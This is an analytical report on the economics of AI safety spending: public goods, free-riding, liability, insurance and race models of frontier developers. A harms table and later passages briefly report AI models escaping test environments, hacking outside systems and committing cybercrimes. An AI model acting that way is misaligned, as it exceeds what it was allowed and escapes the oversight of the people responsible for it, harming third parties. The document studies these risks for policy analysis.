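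But it matters a lot here who makes the effort, whereas under a pure total it would hardly matter. Many safety methods probably remove a fraction of a developer's existing risk, so they remove more when that risk is higher. Halving the careless developer's risk from 10 to 5 per cent lowers the joint risk by 4.8 percentage points, while halving a careful developer's from 2 to 1 per cent lowers it by 0.9. Economists call intermediate cases like this "weaker link" goods. Burnett (2006), in *Introductions of Invasive Species*, uses the term for keeping out foreign pests, where efforts above the lowest still help, but progressively less.

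This makes a strong case for sharing methods. If one of the careful developers discovers a technique that halves risk, the joint risk falls to 12.7 per cent if it keeps the technique to itself, and to 6.9 per cent if it publishes and both rivals adopt it. Even if the discoverer could eliminate its own risk, the joint risk would still be 11.8 per cent.

Most of the benefit of publishing safety information comes from reaching careless developers, so sharing it only among careful companies would lose most of that benefit. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, voluntarily share information with each other, which makes the information a club good. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list doesn't include xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral, the three companies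 that failed the Future of Life Institute's grading in 2026.

Felstead also argues that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, may deter companies from working together on safety even when the law would allow it. Publishing safety work openly probably avoids most of that problem and makes the work available to companies outside the club. People who want to get around the safeguards can read it too, which is a good reason to withhold the details of a misuse filter but a poor reason to withhold a better way to train models.

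This assumes that the careless developer will adopt what it reads. A paper helps if the company is careless because it lacks the know-how, but changes little if the company doesn't want to pay. A company that doesn't want to pay will find a method that takes as much compute as OpenAI's monitoring less appealing than one that costs almost nothing. Researchers who want a method to spread therefore have a reason to make it cheap, even if that makes it somewhat less effective.

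The developer with the highest risk also may not be the least careful. A conscientious company with by far the strongest model could be more dangerous than a sloppy one whose models are two years behind, and it would do the most good by reducing its own risk. Real risks are also not independent. If all three companies train their models in much the same way, one undiscovered flaw could affect them all. In the extreme case, the careful developers fail only when the careless one does, so the joint risk equals the careless developer's 10 per cent and the weakest-link rule holds exactly.

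### AI safety as a global public good

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) consider at length whether AI safety fits the concept of a global public good. The Oxford-led group has sixteen members from universities and policy institutes in several countries, including Britain, China and the United States. They recommend no particular policies and end with a list of research questions.

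Blomquist and colleagues separate the good itself from the tools that help supply it. Everyone benefits if AI systems around the world are safe, but a company or government may still be able to keep the standards, tests and research that make them safe to itself. The distinction is useful because people who call AI safety a global public good often have different things in mind. Blomquist and colleagues compare several international statements from 2024, including one from a meeting of leading AI scientists in Venice that concentrated on technical safety measures and ways to verify them. The Manhattan Declaration, which another group of researchers signed the same month, emphasised shared scientific knowledge, so a government that agreed with both statements would still have to decide which of these to fund.

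On published research, they argue that advances in understanding or strengthening AI systems eventually influence the whole field, even if intellectual property rules restrict them for a time, because researchers have customarily posted papers and code openly. They are right about the past, but this custom can change as the commercial stakes rise. They also don't measure how much safety research spreads or how quickly.

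Trout reaches a similar conclusion from economics. Economists find that spillovers, meaning benefits to firms that didn't pay for the work, are more common for intangible assets such as algorithms than for other assets, and safety research is mostly intangible. Trout expects large spillovers from exploratory research rather than from small improvements to established techniques. Together with the history of reinforcement learning from human feedback, this makes it very likely that spillovers exist, but it provides little evidence of their size.

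Blomquist and colleagues use the same three rules for combining efforts. Their weakest-link example is basic monitoring in every place where companies develop or deploy AI, and their best-shot example is a breakthrough in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as intended). Their example of a good that depends on total effort, the joint development of safety standards, is less convincing. *Friendly AI as a global public good* (Grace, 2016) reproduces a later classification by Barrett that puts common standards in a separate category called coordination. Nobody needs to enforce a common standard for measuring time, for example, because everyone gains from following it. A costly safety standard doesn't fit this category either, because a company can gain by ignoring it while others comply.

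Barrett's later classification also has a category called mutual restraint, for goods that depend on countries not doing something, such as testing nuclear weapons. Grace uses that category for restraint between governments racing to build superintelligent AI. Delays that several companies accept together seem to belong there too.

Blomquist and colleagues see two dangers in their idea. The leading developers may feel less responsible for safety if it is everybody's responsibility, and companies may invest less if others expect them to give away their discoveries while bearing the whole cost. The first danger comes from a confusion, because everyone can share a benefit that only some are responsible for supplying. In the three-developer example, everyone gains when the risk falls, but one company creates about 70 per cent of it. The second danger is harder to dismiss, because sharing a method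 openly makes it very valuable to the world but also stops its discoverer from charging for it.

### When a safety method also advances capabilities

Publishing a safety method can do harm if the method also makes models more capable. Blomquist and colleagues call this overlap the "safety-capability paradox". They say companies can separate some safety work from capability research, including harmful-content detectors, incident response plans, and shutdown mechanisms. Other work is hard to separate, such as making models more reliable or supervising AI systems on tasks too difficult for people to check.

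The line between the two is uncertain. They use interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, as an example of the entanglement, since it might help people both oversee models and build more sophisticated ones. But they later list interpretability tools among the work that developers can credibly separate. Both claims could be right about different pieces of research, which suggests judging each method separately.

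The three-developer example shows roughly when the objection succeeds. Suppose a published method halves a developer's risk but also makes its models more capable, which alone would raise the risk by half. A developer that adopts the whole method then has three-quarters of its original risk. If all three adopt it, the joint risk falls from 13.6 to 10.3 per cent, so publishing was worthwhile despite the side effect.

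If the careless developer takes the capability improvement but leaves out the safety measure, its own risk rises from 10 to 15 per cent. The joint risk rises to 17.5 per cent, even though both careful developers used the method as its inventors intended. The joint risk would have been 13.1 per cent if the discoverer had kept the method to itself.

A lot depends on whether a company can take the capability improvement without the safety benefit. A company can use reinforcement learning from human feedback to train a better assistant without training it to refuse dangerous requests. A shutdown mechanism, however, offers nothing to a company that doesn't want the safety. If rivals would have found the capability improvement within a few months anyway, publishing it has little downside, and secrecy would mostly have delayed the safety benefit.

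Even a purely protective method may lose some of its effect if developers respond by going faster. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies racing towards AI that surpasses human experts. The scenario assumes, rather than forecasts, a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Gan then lets each month of safety research produce 25 per cent more knowledge, much as if all three companies had adopted better research methods. The risk would fall to 63 per cent if the companies kept to the same speed, but they raise capability research from 50 to 61 per cent of compute, and the risk falls only to 66 per cent. Across the higher yields that Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between 26 and 34 per cent of the safety gain.

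Gan also finds that sharing capability research would not necessarily speed up a race. In Gan's model, if every company published all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would slow to the pace that the companies would have chosen together. This gives little reason to think that safety papers revealing a useful capability technique are harmless, since companies would still keep most of their capability research private. Gan notes that keeping research private or delaying publication restores the incentive to race, and that the model leaves out foreign rivals, who would also see published findings.

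For safety methods that are hard to separate from capabilities, Blomquist and colleagues suggest sharing the main principles widely while protecting the sensitive details, perhaps through a trusted intermediary. The intermediary would be most useful if it could require companies to adopt the safety measure before receiving those details. The Frontier Model Forum might be able to do this, but Felstead found very few public details about how its members share information.

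## Free-riding and the private reasons to spend

A company that pays for safety bears the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit, so it has a reason to spend less than its share and rely on what others spend, which economists call free-riding. Companies also have private reasons to spend on safety, such as keeping customers and avoiding lawsuits. Whether these reasons offset the incentive to free-ride depends mostly on who would suffer the harm.

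The philosopher Tim Juvshik applied the idea to AI in *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem*, after an open letter in March 2023 asked developers to pause training models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. Juvshik argues that a company that paused would fall behind rivals that would still share in the benefits of more careful development, and therefore expects voluntary restraint to fail without enforcement. The argument holds for safety, but Juvshik also calls AI itself a public good, like a subway. AI and subways are closer to club goods, because their operators can charge for access.

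### How much safety developers buy on their own

The economist Paul Samuelson showed in 1954 that society should keep buying a public good until the benefit of one more unit, added up over everyone who enjoys it, equals its cost. Ordinary prices don't lead people to that point because, as Samuelson explained, each person has a selfish interest in giving "false signals" about how much they want the good (quoted in the blog post *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind*, 2017). If an industry body charged each developer according to how much it said it valued safety research, every developer would gain by understating that value.

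Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that larger groups fall further short of providing the optimal amount of a collective good, because each member gets a smaller share of the benefit from its own contribution. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) gives a general model of people who contribute without an agreement. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own contribution.

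Suppose three developers spend a total of S on safety, and each values that total at 10 ln S, where ln is the natural logarithm. One more unit of safety costs 1 and is worth about 10/S to each developer, so its value falls as S grows. People outside the companies value the total at 270 ln S. These numbers are invented, and the example treats safety as the sum of the developers' spending.

A developer acting alone keeps spending as long as its own benefit, 10/S, is more than the cost, 1, so spending stops at 10. If the three agree to do what is best for them as a group, they count the benefit to all three, 30/S, and stop at 30. Someone who also counted the benefit to outsiders would use 300/S and stop at 300.

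| Whose benefit counts | Total spending | Net benefit to the developers | Net benefit to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer's own | 10 | 59 | 681 |
| All three developers' | 30 | 72 | 990 |
| Everyone's | 300 | −129 | 1,411 |

The gap between 10 and 30 comes from free-riding between developers, who could close it themselves because agreeing to spend 30 would leave them better off as a group. Cooperation within the industry does not address the gap between 30 and 300, which comes from harm to outsiders. Spending 300 would leave the developers about 201 worse off than spending 30, so they will not agree to it unless someone compensates them or they care about outsiders for moral reasons.

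Industry cooperation is still worth having. It supplies only 20 of the missing 290 units, but it secures about 42 per cent of the missing benefit because the early units are worth the most. Nearly all of that benefit goes to outsiders. The percentage depends on the logarithm and on the figure of 270. For a global catastrophe, outsiders' share of the benefit is probably much larger than the nine-tenths assumed here, because the developers' owners and staff are a tiny fraction of humanity.

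Adding developers widens the first gap. Six developers with the same values would still stop at 10 if they acted separately, but the best level for them jointly would be 60. The three-developer example also determines only total spending, so one developer might pay for all 10 units while the other two pay nothing. If one developer valued safety slightly more, at 12 ln S, and the others at 9 ln S, that developer would pay for all 12 units, because at that level another unit is worth only 0.75 to each of the others. Olson called this pattern the exploitation of the great by the small.

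The same two gaps appear when developers choose how much risk to take. In *Safety and performance with competing managers*, the blogger quevivasbien imagines two developers who can each take a gamble that triples their own payoff but adds an independent 50% chance that everyone gets nothing. If both play safe, each gets 1. If only one gambles, it can expect 1.5 and the other 0.5. If both gamble, each can expect 0.75. Gambling has the higher expected payoff whatever the other developer does, so both gamble and expect less than if both had played safe. An enforceable agreement would solve the problem.

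Suppose the gamble were more profitable and multiplied the payoff by five. Two gambling developers could then each expect 1.25, which is more than they get by playing safe. They would have no reason to agree to stop, even though everyone else would face a 75 per cent chance of disaster.

The pure free-riding model underestimates some kinds of giving. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that it predicts almost nobody in a large population will give to charity, which is false, and concluded that a realistic model must include other motives. Companies differ from charitable donors, but they too may get something from their own contribution besides a share in the public benefit.

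### What a developer gains from its own spending

Safety is often part of what a customer is paying for. A bank won't let an AI agent move money if the agent sometimes invents account numbers, and a developer that fixed the problem would win the bank's business. Trout expects competition to produce much of the spending on such fixes, because frequent errors hold back sales. Some economists argue that market pressure can largely replace the threat of lawsuits when customers can judge how safe a product is.

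Customers often can't see how safe a product is. In the models that Trout reviews, the less they can see, the further companies' care tends to fall below the best level. People choosing a chatbot can check how often it makes things up, because testers publish comparisons. A company that connects an AI system to its whole business will find it much harder to work out what might go wrong.

Liability, the legal duty to compensate people one has injured, can protect people who never bought anything from the developer. In principle it could close the second gap, because a company that always paid for the full harm it caused would treat outsiders' losses as its own. But victims have to show who harmed them, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that it can be difficult to trace a harm to a particular design choice. The developer, the business that built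 an application on the model, the company that deployed it and the user may all share responsibility.

A developer has less reason to spend on safety when it could cause more damage than it can pay for. Suppose a developer worth $300 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $3 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $30 billion, but the developer can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $3 billion. It would turn down a $5 billion precaution that removed the risk entirely, even though the precaution would be worth six times its cost.

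Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Trout tested how far the problem applied to AI developers by considering whether they could pay a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. On 2025 figures, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon could easily have paid it, while many start-ups probably couldn't. Trout was somewhat surprised to conclude that inability to pay was not the industry's main problem. That seems right for a $20 billion accident, but not for a pandemic that costs trillions, and after human extinction there would be no courts. A government might also rescue a developer it considered essential to national security, or pay for the emergency response itself, and in either case the company would pay less of the bill.

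Fear of bankruptcy can lead a company to take more care or less. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which owners stand to lose their future profits as well as their current assets. Owners may take more care than is efficient if they mainly fear that an accident will ruin them, but they take less if they mainly fear running out of money before an accident happens. Trout thinks the leading start-ups, which were making large losses in 2025, worry more about falling behind competitors than about a rare accident.

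An insurer that charges careless developers higher premiums turns a small chance of an enormous bill into a smaller but certain bill every year, which managers are less likely to ignore. Insurers can also inspect their clients, refuse to cover them and pay for research. American car insurers fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. The nuclear industry's own insurer requires plant owners to join the institute that inspects their plants, and uses the inspections to help set premiums. But a company has less reason to be careful when someone else pays for its accidents, which economists call moral hazard. Insurance makes the public safer only if the insurer's supervision outweighs this effect.

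Trout found that in 2025 insurers were doing little about catastrophic AI risks. Ordinary business policies probably covered most small accidents, such as a chatbot's bad advice, though some insurers had begun to exclude AI. Policies almost always excluded war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they capped the payment for any one claim. A company also has no financial reason to insure against damage it could never pay for. Trout therefore wants governments to make developers insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single specialised insurer owned jointly by the developers. Trout works for an AI insurer and so has an interest in this proposal, but the studies of environmental damage that Trout cites find that companies with few assets take less care and that compulsory insurance can help.

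Developers also compete for staff. Good researchers are scarce, and some will only work for a company whose approach to safety they trust. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Sutskever, joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning. Competition for these researchers gives developers a reason to have a visible safety team and to let it publish. It gives them less reason to pay for security and monitoring, which few applicants see.

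Finally, the people who own and run these companies would die in a global catastrophe too, so they have a strong personal reason to avoid one, but their own loss would be a very small part of the total. Suppose an owner would pay $100 million to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If the world's 8 billion people would each pay $1,000 for the same cut, it is worth $8 trillion to them, or 80,000 times as much. An owner can also expect to become extremely rich if things go well, especially if their company gets there first. Trout notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic once put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. Anthropic still builds frontier models, so believing the danger is real clearly doesn't determine how much a developer will do about it.

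### Tsoy's model of providers and the firms that use their models

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market in which one provider trains a language model and several competing firms build products on it. The example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency pays for the mistake through fines or a damaged reputation, while the provider pays nothing directly. Events happen in this order:

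1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model, which benefits every firm.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add with its own data, which benefits only its own product.
4. The firms compete by choosing how much to produce.

A firm's unit cost is *a* + *b*/*N*^β, where *N* is the effective amount of safety training behind its product. More training does not change *a*, but it lowers the accident costs in the second term, and β determines how quickly they fall.

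The firms spend more on safety than would maximise the combined profits of the provider and all the firms. A firm with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. Much of that firm's gain is business moved from other firms, not a gain for the industry as a whole. Firms don't free-ride at this stage, because they can't benefit from the training added to a rival's chatbot.

Tsoy also compares the firms' spending with the level that maximises "market welfare", the sum of the firms' profits and the value customers get from the products. By this benchmark the firms overinvest only when competition is strong, specifically when γ²(*m* − 1) + γ > 2, where *m* is the number of firms and γ measures how interchangeable their products are, from 0 to 1. Two firms can never meet this condition. Three firms meet it when γ is above about 0.78, and ten firms when it is above about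 0.42.

The provider, by contrast, may invest too little by both benchmarks, because it pays for all of its safety training but recovers only part of the benefit through fees. Suppose that the firms pay by subscription and have as much bargaining power as the provider, and that the value of the provider's training to them grows with the square root of its amount. As long as the firms still add some training of their own, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider supplies only a quarter of the best amount. The firms would together be willing to pay for more, but they don't arrange it because each negotiates with the provider separately. The provider can invest too much if the firms leave all the safety training to it, compete fiercely and have little bargaining power.

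In this model, moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider passes the cost on. Making the provider liable for additional harm leads to more safety training if training can prevent most of that harm. If it can't, the extra liability mainly makes the business less profitable, and investment may fall.

Tsoy's results apply to ordinary mistakes, like the travel agency's bad advice, and not to catastrophic risks, which Tsoy excludes. Market welfare also leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. Including that harm, as an appendix does, raises the best level of investment if training can prevent most of it. So a firm that overinvests by Tsoy's benchmarks may still be spending too little once everyone's losses are counted.

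In the three-developer example, suppose that each unit a developer spends on safety also wins it 0.8 units' worth of business from the other two. Each unit then has a net cost of only 0.2, so spending rises until 10/S equals 0.2, at S = 50. That is well above 30, the best level for the developers as a group, but 250 units below the best level for everyone. Private incentives would raise spending to 300 only if each unit won about 0.97 units of business, which is nearly its whole cost.

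### Which harms private incentives reach

They may well repay that much for some kinds of safety work. The table gives a rough judgement for five harms, several of them adapted from Trout's examples.

| Harm | Who suffers | Private pressure to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a customer wrong advice | The customer | Strong, because customers notice and leave |
| A coding agent's mistake shuts down a client's systems | The client and its users | Fairly strong, because a large client can sue |
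| A user makes sexual images of someone without their consent | A third party | Weak, because the victim is not a customer and may not know which model the user chose |
| A model escapes during testing and commits cybercrimes | Third parties | Moderate if investigators trace it, otherwise weak |
| An attacker uses a model to start a pandemic | Everyone | Weak compared with the harm, which far exceeds what the company could pay |

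Bengio and colleagues similarly find that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and when they fall on third parties. Delay matters partly because managers often hold a post for only a few years and have to report profits every quarter. Rare harms weaken the incentive further, because a developer that neglects a one-in-a-hundred risk will probably look as safe as a careful one for years, and more profitable.

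Commercial pressure provides some protection against catastrophe as a by-product, because the same work often prevents both small and large accidents. For example, a model that reliably follows instructions is more useful to a travel agency and perhaps less likely to escape human control. But several of the most important precautions, such as refusing to help with biological weapons or holding a model back for more tests, tend to reduce a developer's sales.

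Trout offers some evidence that companies neglect catastrophic risks in particular. In a survey of machine learning experts, 70 per cent said that safety research should have a higher priority. When the question also gave everyday problems such as biased decisions as examples of safety research, that share barely changed, but fewer people chose the strongest answer, "much more". This is thin evidence about what companies neglect, because the survey measured opinions rather than spending and the comparison rests on a change in the question's wording.

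Developers do spend something on these risks. OpenAI, for example, is paying for the monitoring of its riskiest work instead of billing customers for it. It may still expect to benefit by avoiding another embarrassing case of a model's escape from a test environment. Its leaders may also think the monitoring is right. Outsiders can't tell the motive from the spending alone, but the motive affects how long the spending will last. A company that monitors its models to avoid embarrassment has less reason to continue if the public loses interest.

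## How competition for the lead lowers safety

A developer racing for the lead may cut safety even if it would bear the full cost of an accident. It does so because moving faster improves its chance of winning something valuable, whereas a free-rider skimps on safety because others bear part of the harm or the cost. A perfect liability law, which made every developer pay for all the damage it caused, would end the free-riding, but developers would still race for the lead.

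The argument goes back to a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* measures how much the team minds losing.

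Teams can cut safety even when a disaster would harm only the winner. This is the case when *e* is 1, because losing is then as bad as a disaster and the losing team is no worse off if the winner's AI goes wrong. If there are two teams, μ is 1 and neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, each chooses a safety level of 0.5. A disaster is then 50 per cent likely, and each team has a 25 per cent chance of building a successful AI, compared with 50 per cent if both had taken every precaution. If *e* is only 0.5, the same two teams take every precaution. Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. When *e* is 1 and the teams know each other's capability, the risk of disaster rises to 67 per cent, because the leader cuts safety most when its rival is close behind.

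Free-riding on a rival's release can even slow companies down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms with similar technology that each decide whether to release it now or test it privately first. An early release wins a larger market share and shows everyone whether the technology is safe. If private tests are reliable, neither firm learns much from an early release, but both may still release early to avoid losing customers. If private tests are unreliable, each firm may prefer to wait and see what happens to its rival, so fewer release early than would maximise their joint profits. The model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product and prevent further harm, so it fits faulty software better than a loss of control over AI.

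Companies race harder when they have more to gain from being first. Choi and colleagues describe three advantages for an early leader in AI. The leader's users generate data that improve its models, its best models help its staff build the next ones, and customers find it hard to switch once an AI agent has learned their habits. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations in the trillions of dollars. Goldman Sachs expected companies to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. Frontier developers can recoup that spending only by keeping their customers.

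The evidence on how companies behave under this pressure is mixed. Basu described a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This is consistent with a race, but also with ordinary negligence. In the same week, Altman said OpenAI would postpone its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". But the company was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so the delay may not have been much of a sacrifice.

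### How Gan's takeoff model works

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three racing companies in the most detailed attempt to separate the effect of the race from the effect of free-riding. The companies go through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 over this period.

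Each company's compute, *K*, doubles every six months. In the baseline, a company uses 50 per cent of it for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and the remaining 45 per cent to serve customers. The company chooses only the research share, *x*, and keeps it fixed for the whole period.

Capability grows at the rate φ(*F*) × √(*xK*), so a company needs four times as much research compute to progress twice as fast. Better models make research more productive, so φ(*F*) rises tenfold over the period. At the baseline shares, the period lasts 18 months. The first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second about 3. Halving the research share delays the end by only four months, because a slower company has more chips by the time it reaches each level.

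Safety knowledge, *S*, grows by about 1.03 units per year of safety research at the baseline share. Half of that growth needs no dedicated compute, and the other half increases with the square root of the safety share, so a company that quadruples its safety share learns only 1.5 times as fast.

The hazard, λ, is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe may occur:

λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *dF*/*dt*] × *e*^(−*S*)

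The term *h*(*F*) measures how dangerous it is to keep using a model at capability level *F*, and the company faces this danger for as long as it stays at that level. The term *k*(*F*) × *dF*/*dt* is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it grows with the speed of progress. Safety knowledge reduces both, and one year's worth multiplies the hazard at every later capability level by *e*^(−1.03), or about 0.36.

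The cumulative hazard, *H*, is the sum of the hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). At full speed *H* is about 1.39, which gives a probability of 75 per cent. Three-quarters of that hazard comes in the last three months. Going slower lets researchers learn more before they reach the dangerous levels, but it also means spending longer at each level. Delay reduces risk only if the extra learning outweighs the extra exposure, as it does in most of Gan's baseline.

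A catastrophe caused by any of the three companies destroys the value of all of them. If no catastrophe occurs, each company keeps a business of equal value, and one also wins a prize worth half of the industry's total value. A one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 2.5, so a company a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55 per cent of the time instead of a third of the time.

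### How much of the danger comes from the race

In this model, a company slows down by a month only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard enough to be worthwhile for the company. Gan calculates the required reduction when three companies race, when they follow a common rule, and in two intermediate cases. The common rule sets the same research share for all three, chosen to maximise their combined value.

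| Situation | Cut in cumulative hazard needed for one more month's delay | Research share | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 0.083 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Companies race, but each counts all the hazard its research creates | 0.028 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Companies choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.0075 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
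| Common rule | 0.0025 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

With *N* companies, the racing requirement is *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, where *r* is the monthly discount rate of 0.25 per cent, π is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ measures how much a head start improves a company's odds of winning the prize. Under the common rule, the requirement is only *r*, because the companies still want their profits sooner but arriving earlier together doesn't change any company's chance of winning.

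Racing is riskier than the common rule for two reasons. First, each company counts only a third of the hazard it creates, because two-thirds of the value that a catastrophe would destroy belongs to its rivals. This is an externality within the industry, like the one behind the gap between 10 and 30 units of safety spending in the earlier example. Second, the companies are competing for a prize. When each company counts all of its own hazard, so that only this competition remains, the risk is still 33 per cent, more than five times the risk under the common rule.

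The share of the risk gap between racing and the common rule that Gan attributes to the contest depends on whether the contest or the externality is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap. Removing the externality first lowers the risk to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. The average of the two orders is 65 per cent, so quoting the 91 per cent alone is misleading. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the hazard needs three times as large a cut in the hazard before it will give up the same advantage, and that advantage includes its chance of the prize.

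In this model, a rule on safety spending reduces risk much less than a rule on speed. If every company raises its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, the risk falls from 75 to 53.6 per cent. The companies offset some of the benefit by putting all their remaining compute, 75 per cent of the total, into capability research. Gan's formulas imply that the risk would have fallen to about 46 per cent if they had kept capability research at 50 per cent. Adding a common rule on research to the 25 per cent safety share lowers the risk to 4.1 per cent. Most of that improvement comes from the slower pace, since the common rule gives a risk of about 6 per cent even with a 5 per cent safety share.

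Companies would probably speed up less than the model predicts. The model gives no weight to revenue from customers, so a company can stop serving them at no loss, whereas a real developer needs that revenue to buy chips and keep its investors. The square root in the learning formula also limits what extra safety spending can do. If safety research benefits more from compute than Gan assumes, a minimum safety share would be more beneficial than the model predicts.

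### Which assumptions matter

These numbers describe a scenario and are not a forecast. The 18 months, the 75 per cent risk and the three companies are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes AI forecasts. Gan used another judgement from that example, a risk of about 40 per cent under a strict safety regime, to set how quickly safety research reduces risk. Gan chose many of the other inputs, including the prize's share of the industry's value.

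Gan also based the strength of the contest on an assumption rather than data, calculating how strong it would have to be for racing companies to put half of their compute into research. Gan therefore attributes to the contest whatever part of that share the discount rate and the externality cannot explain. This would be a mistake if companies race partly because their leaders think the danger is much lower than 75 per cent.

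The results are sensitive to the full-speed risk. If that risk is 25 per cent, removing the contest first closes 69 per cent of the gap, and the average over the two orders is 44 per cent. If it is 15 per cent, removing the contest first closes only 35 per cent. Below about 11.8 per cent, the contest accounts for none of the gap, because companies would put more than half their compute into research even with no prize for speed. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, and Amodei's estimate was 10 to 25 per cent. Those figures aren't specifically about a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous than the average future, but they make it quite plausible that the heads of some companies would want to go fast even without a prize.

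Several other changes weaken the results or break them:

| Change to the baseline | Result |
|---|---|
| Takeoff takes 36 months at full speed | Much the same: racing gives a 75% risk and the common rule 4% |
| Takeoff takes less than about 13 months | No strength of contest makes 50% research a stable choice; at the original strength, companies race at 95% |
| More than 79% of the hazard comes from having models in use, instead of 50% | No strength of contest makes 50% research a stable choice |
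| The strict safety regime leaves a risk above about 49%, instead of 40% | No strength of contest makes 50% research a stable choice |
| The prize is a quarter of the industry's value, instead of half | Racing companies use 8.4% for research, and the risk is 49% |
| Safety research is half as productive | Gan found no stable outcome in which all three choose the same research share |

A short takeoff is a problem because it concentrates the same total risk in fewer months. Each month at a dangerous level is then riskier, so there is more reason to get through that level quickly. In the extreme case where safety researchers learn nothing from extra time, a delay only prolongs the exposure, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the companies down. In this model, the case for slowing down therefore depends mostly on safety researchers using the extra time well.

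The common rule is also an idealised benchmark, because it assumes that three companies spend almost nothing on capability research for nearly six years and that no foreign rival catches up. If the rule may delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best research share is 7.7 per cent and the risk is 47 per cent. That risk is still much lower than 75 per cent, and it is a more realistic guide to what a domestic rule might achieve. The rule also leaves out the interests of people outside the industry, who would suffer most of the harm in a catastrophe but would also wait longer for any benefits of better AI.

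### Why the White House Accord does not slow the race in the model

The Accord's controls and audits leave each company free to choose its own research share. A company that complies in full gains as much from speed as before, so in Gan's model all three continue at 50 per cent. Audits might still reduce the risk by prompting companies to do more or better safety research, though faster racing would offset part of that reduction. Putting the Accord's four layers into law would make them binding, but each company would still choose its own speed.

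In the model, a voluntary promise to slow down would also fail unless it bound all three companies. If they were all moving at the slow pace set by the common rule, each could improve its chance of winning the prize by quietly speeding up. One company slowing down alone also achieves much less than all three slowing down by the same amount.

This prediction follows almost directly from how the model represents the Accord. In the model, a company's speed depends only on its research share, which the Accord doesn't mention. In practice, an auditor might find something alarming enough for a board to stop a training run, much as OpenAI interrupted part of its training in August. The model doesn't include such events, and Gan acknowledges that it cannot measure how well monitoring and oversight work. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that audits will slow the industry in ordinary months, when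 they find nothing alarming.

The signatories could use their regular meetings to agree on a pace for research, but competitors who agree to hold back research may face antitrust problems. Gan notes that even meetings to set safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. A government limit would avoid much of this difficulty and would also stop a company from leaving the agreement when it fell behind.

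### The number of developers and their resources

In Gan's baseline, each developer races harder when there are more developers. With two companies, each puts 11 per cent of its compute into research, and the risk is 53 per cent. With three, the share rises to 50 per cent and the risk to 75 per cent. With four or five, the share is 95 per cent, the most the model allows, and the risk reaches 81 per cent. As the number of companies grows, each takes into account a smaller share of the hazard it creates and has more rivals to take the prize from.

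These figures are based on a constant total hazard for the industry at any given research share, regardless of the number of companies. That isolates the effect on incentives, but a fourth company would presumably add some danger. When Gan gives every company a fixed hazard instead, the pressure from the contest is greatest with three companies, and each may do less research as others join. The total risk still rises in every case up to five companies, because something can go wrong at more of them.

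Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a disaster. When a fixed pool of industry resources is split among more firms, more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

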